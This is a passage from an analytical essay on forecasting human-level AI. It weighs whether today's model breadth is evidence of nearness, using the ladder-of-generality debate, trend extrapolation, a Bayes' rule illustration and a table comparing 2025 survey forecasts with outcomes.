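Language models can already learn a task from a few examples in the user's request, but only for a limited set of tasks. Making learning efficient across all tasks may require several methods rather than one.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe only two times when the top of the ladder looked close, the 1950s and the present, so they have not shown that it looks close from every rung. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes marvelling at the realism of computer graphics, then laughing at the same images a year later, after someone had worked out how to simulate moving hair. People may likewise fail to notice what an AI model lacks until a better one has it, which could explain the illusion of being close. If so, the feeling of being close tells us little about the actual distance, since people would have it almost anywhere on the ladder, but this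 doesn't mean the top is far away.

The ladder also has a limit that matters for premise 4. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that each new task now takes less effort in translation and games, but they deny that this has happened where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing on real roads. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so a system may have to acquire it separately in each industry or even each firm. If they are right, breadth in fields where mistakes do little harm is poor evidence about fields where the consequences are serious.

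The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress. The group points out that teenagers learn to drive within months without practising regularly, and that some drive acceptably after no more than twenty hours. It concludes that self-driving cars progressed slowly because the software needed so much data, and it sees no reason to assume that future systems will need as much. It also argues that generality speeds up adoption. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy and install anything.

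The first point refutes the idea of a fixed limit on how quickly a system can learn, but the comparison with teenagers overstates how quickly people learn, because a new driver has already spent sixteen years watching things move and guessing what other people will do. The absence of a fixed limit also doesn't mean that data efficiency will improve soon. The second point is about assistants. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan can ignore a bad answer, but a passenger in a driverless car can't ignore the car's bad decisions.

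The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks at a similar succession of techniques and draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he accepts that every technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks each curve is steeper than the last, so that together they produce steady exponential growth. The paper argues that such disagreements are mainly about how technology changes over the long run rather than about AI itself. The ladder and Kurzweil's series of curves fit much the same history, so the history cannot settle how many rungs are left.

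### Whether people are general

Another objection is that no level of breadth counts as fully general, not even a human's. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call human generality an illusion. The colleagues include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the view that language models will reach human level. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program and good only compared with other people.

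The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She thinks abilities can even conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that no finite brain can be good at everything, but that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

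That answer is correct, but most possible problems interest no one. A forecast of human-level AI is about nearly all the intellectual work people can do, which is a long but finite list. Whether that list counts as "general" does not affect the forecast.

The objection weakens the strong form more. If there is a single general intelligence, success in law, mathematics and code may indicate how much of it a system has, and so how the system will do at the rest of the list. Otherwise, it shows only that the system is good at those three, and every other item needs its own forecast. The strong common factor in benchmark scores is some evidence that the abilities of AI models improve together, although overlapping training data could produce the same pattern.

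### Present abilities and measured trends

A description of what systems can do now leaves out how fast they got there. If two systems have the same breadth, but one took three years to reach it and the other took thirty, a sensible forecaster would expect different things from them next year. On this view, measured trends are better evidence than any list of present abilities.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. On the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100 means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57 about 29 months later. At that rate, roughly a point a month, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But the two models had identical scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed, which add up to 7 points out of 30. If those three scores stay the same and the other seven reach their maximum, the total would be 77. The same results therefore support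 either a forecast of 2029 or no date, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

Trends have misled people in both directions. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human abilities in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching those abilities would take a century or more.

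In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating trends works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but not for tasks it cannot do at all, and that people who reason from present abilities usually expect too little progress. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would do best where programmers could specify the rules for every contingency. Three years later, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not include question answering, programming or mathematics.

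Erdil extends this criticism to economics. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect over ten years starts from the 20% of work, by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that automating 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work, would be worthwhile and would cut its costs by 15%. This gives a gain of about 0.8% in output for the same inputs. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a slightly better version of today's language models, but not for systems that will do things nobody has yet seen a machine do.

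Erdil's own method uses the human brain as a measure of difficulty. He puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning what an adult knows takes the brain around 10²⁴ operations. Developers already train models with more than that, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while people have so far used perhaps 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between these two figures, counting in powers of ten. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding such a method. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then suggests that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

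Most of this result comes from the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for or against that assumption. Forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s also compared computers with brains and were wrong. Erdil's argument for taking human-level AI by 2030 seriously doesn't use breadth as evidence, so it would be just as strong if today's models could only play chess.

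### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from any survey. Call human-level AI "near" if it arrives within 20 years and "far" if it does not. Suppose a forecaster who has not yet considered breadth gives a 10% chance that it is near, so the odds are 1 to 9. Then

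new odds = old odds × (chance of today's breadth if near ÷ chance of today's breadth if far)

If today's breadth is four times as likely in the near case, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, the odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

A defender and a sceptic may well agree on how likely today's breadth was if human-level AI is near. Suppose they both put the chance at 60%. The figure is below 100% because systems eighteen years short of human level could still be narrow. Their forecasts then depend entirely on how likely they think today's breadth was if human-level AI is far off.

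| Chance of today's breadth if human-level AI is far | How many times likelier if near | Probability that it is near |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 57% |
| 15% | 4 | 31% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 60% | 1 | 10% |

The last row describes someone who thinks breadth is equally likely whether or not the forecast event will happen. Breadth should not change that person's forecast, however impressive the systems are.

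Sceptics have a good reason to assign a high probability to seeing this breadth even if human-level AI is far off. A program that predicts its training text well will be competent in many fields, whatever else it lacks, because the text covers so many. The ladder of generality also supports a high figure, since breadth has been growing for decades without human-level AI.

Defenders can reply that this is hindsight. Few people who thought in 2015 that human-level AI was far off expected a single program to write essays, repair software and prove theorems within ten years. But judging by Ng's table, enthusiasts didn't expect it either. An outcome that surprised both sides equally is no evidence for either. If the chance of such breadth were 6% in the near case and 1.5% in the far case, it would be very surprising in both, but the ratio would still be four and the forecast would still be 31%.

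The same disagreement appears among people who expect fast progress. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, with Erdil, who has publicly argued that human-level AI is several decades away. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is distant, if they consider high scores a poor measure of progress towards it. In the illustration's terms, such a forecaster thinks high scores are quite likely in the far case too.

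A forecaster using the rule can easily count evidence twice. Someone might treat success in mathematics and success in code as separate evidence, each four times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is not. The odds would become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But developers train models for both fields with the same method, so someone who knew about the success in mathematics would already have expected success in code. Failures belong in the calculation too. If breadth multiplies the odds by four and AI's inability to form lasting memories halves them, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

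The weak form of premise 4 affects the starting probability. Suppose a forecaster would have said 20% but cut this to 10% because earlier experts had been so wrong. At most, the weak form would restore the 20%. Any further increase has to come from the strong form.

Other evidence might separate the two cases better than breadth does. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, and Arvind Narayanan looked for observations that would change their minds. Cotra suggested testing whether training on games, code and simulations carries over to messy tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan agreed that significant carry-over would count strongly against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding,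 even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell. His views would also change substantially if AI companies began to let their systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

These observations are informative because a sceptic like Narayanan does not expect them soon. They also concern reliability and serious errors, where the evidence on current systems is weakest. For example, METR found that AI had sped up research at Anthropic considerably, but people were still in control of it.

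### Forecasts from both sides

AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that this would lead to systems far beyond human ability. In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, half of the 421 respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people to exist by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. These respondents are not typical of AI researchers. The survey reached them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

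On the other side, Narayanan told Cotra that economic transformation would come "gradually over decades". Erdil is somewhere in between, since his two positions, a chance of 10% or more by 2030 and a best guess several decades away, are compatible. All these forecasts date from 2025, before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and some of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

The two sides are partly forecasting different events. AI Futures Project focuses on what AI systems can do inside the companies that build them, while Narayanan focuses on what happens to everyone else. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. Both sides would be partly right if a very capable system appeared in 2030 and the economy then transformed slowly. They disagree directly about whether AI could speed up its own development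 enough to overcome the delays Narayanan relies on.

The choice of event also explains some very confident forecasts. In an example Kapoor and Narayanan give, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%. The question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this definition too watered down for the forecast to be very informative about the effects of AI.

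### Forecasters who expected too little

The recent record of short-term forecasts does not support discounting every optimistic forecast about AI, though people who cite the failures of the 1950s and 1960s often conclude that we should. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted several figures for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, working with the AI Digest and AI Futures Project, later compared their median answers with the outcomes.

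| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
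| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents were close on two measures, too low on three and too high on two. Their largest error in dollars was underestimating revenue. Part of that error arose because the survey started from OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, which was out of date. But even threefold growth from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They expected too much on the software repairs, but many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, which may explain some of the shortfall.

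This group was among the most optimistic available. Lowering all its forecasts because Simon and Minsky had been too optimistic would have made them less accurate on cybersecurity, computer use and revenue. The experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2026 also seem to have underestimated growth in 80% time horizons.

None of this shows that the optimists are right about human-level AI. Respondents who expected it by 2030 predicted the 2025 figures about as well as those who expected it later, so we cannot use accuracy over one year to decide which group to believe over twenty. Respondents also predicted benchmark scores better than effects in the wider world, and the long-term dispute is largely about how the two are connected.

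The long-term record is also one-sided, regardless of anyone's judgement. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can show that a forecast was too late, even though the sceptics may turn out to be further off. If Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence is already here, many sceptical forecasts have failed as well. The record is good evidence that Simon and Minsky were mistaken, but we cannot use it to estimate how often people expect too little.
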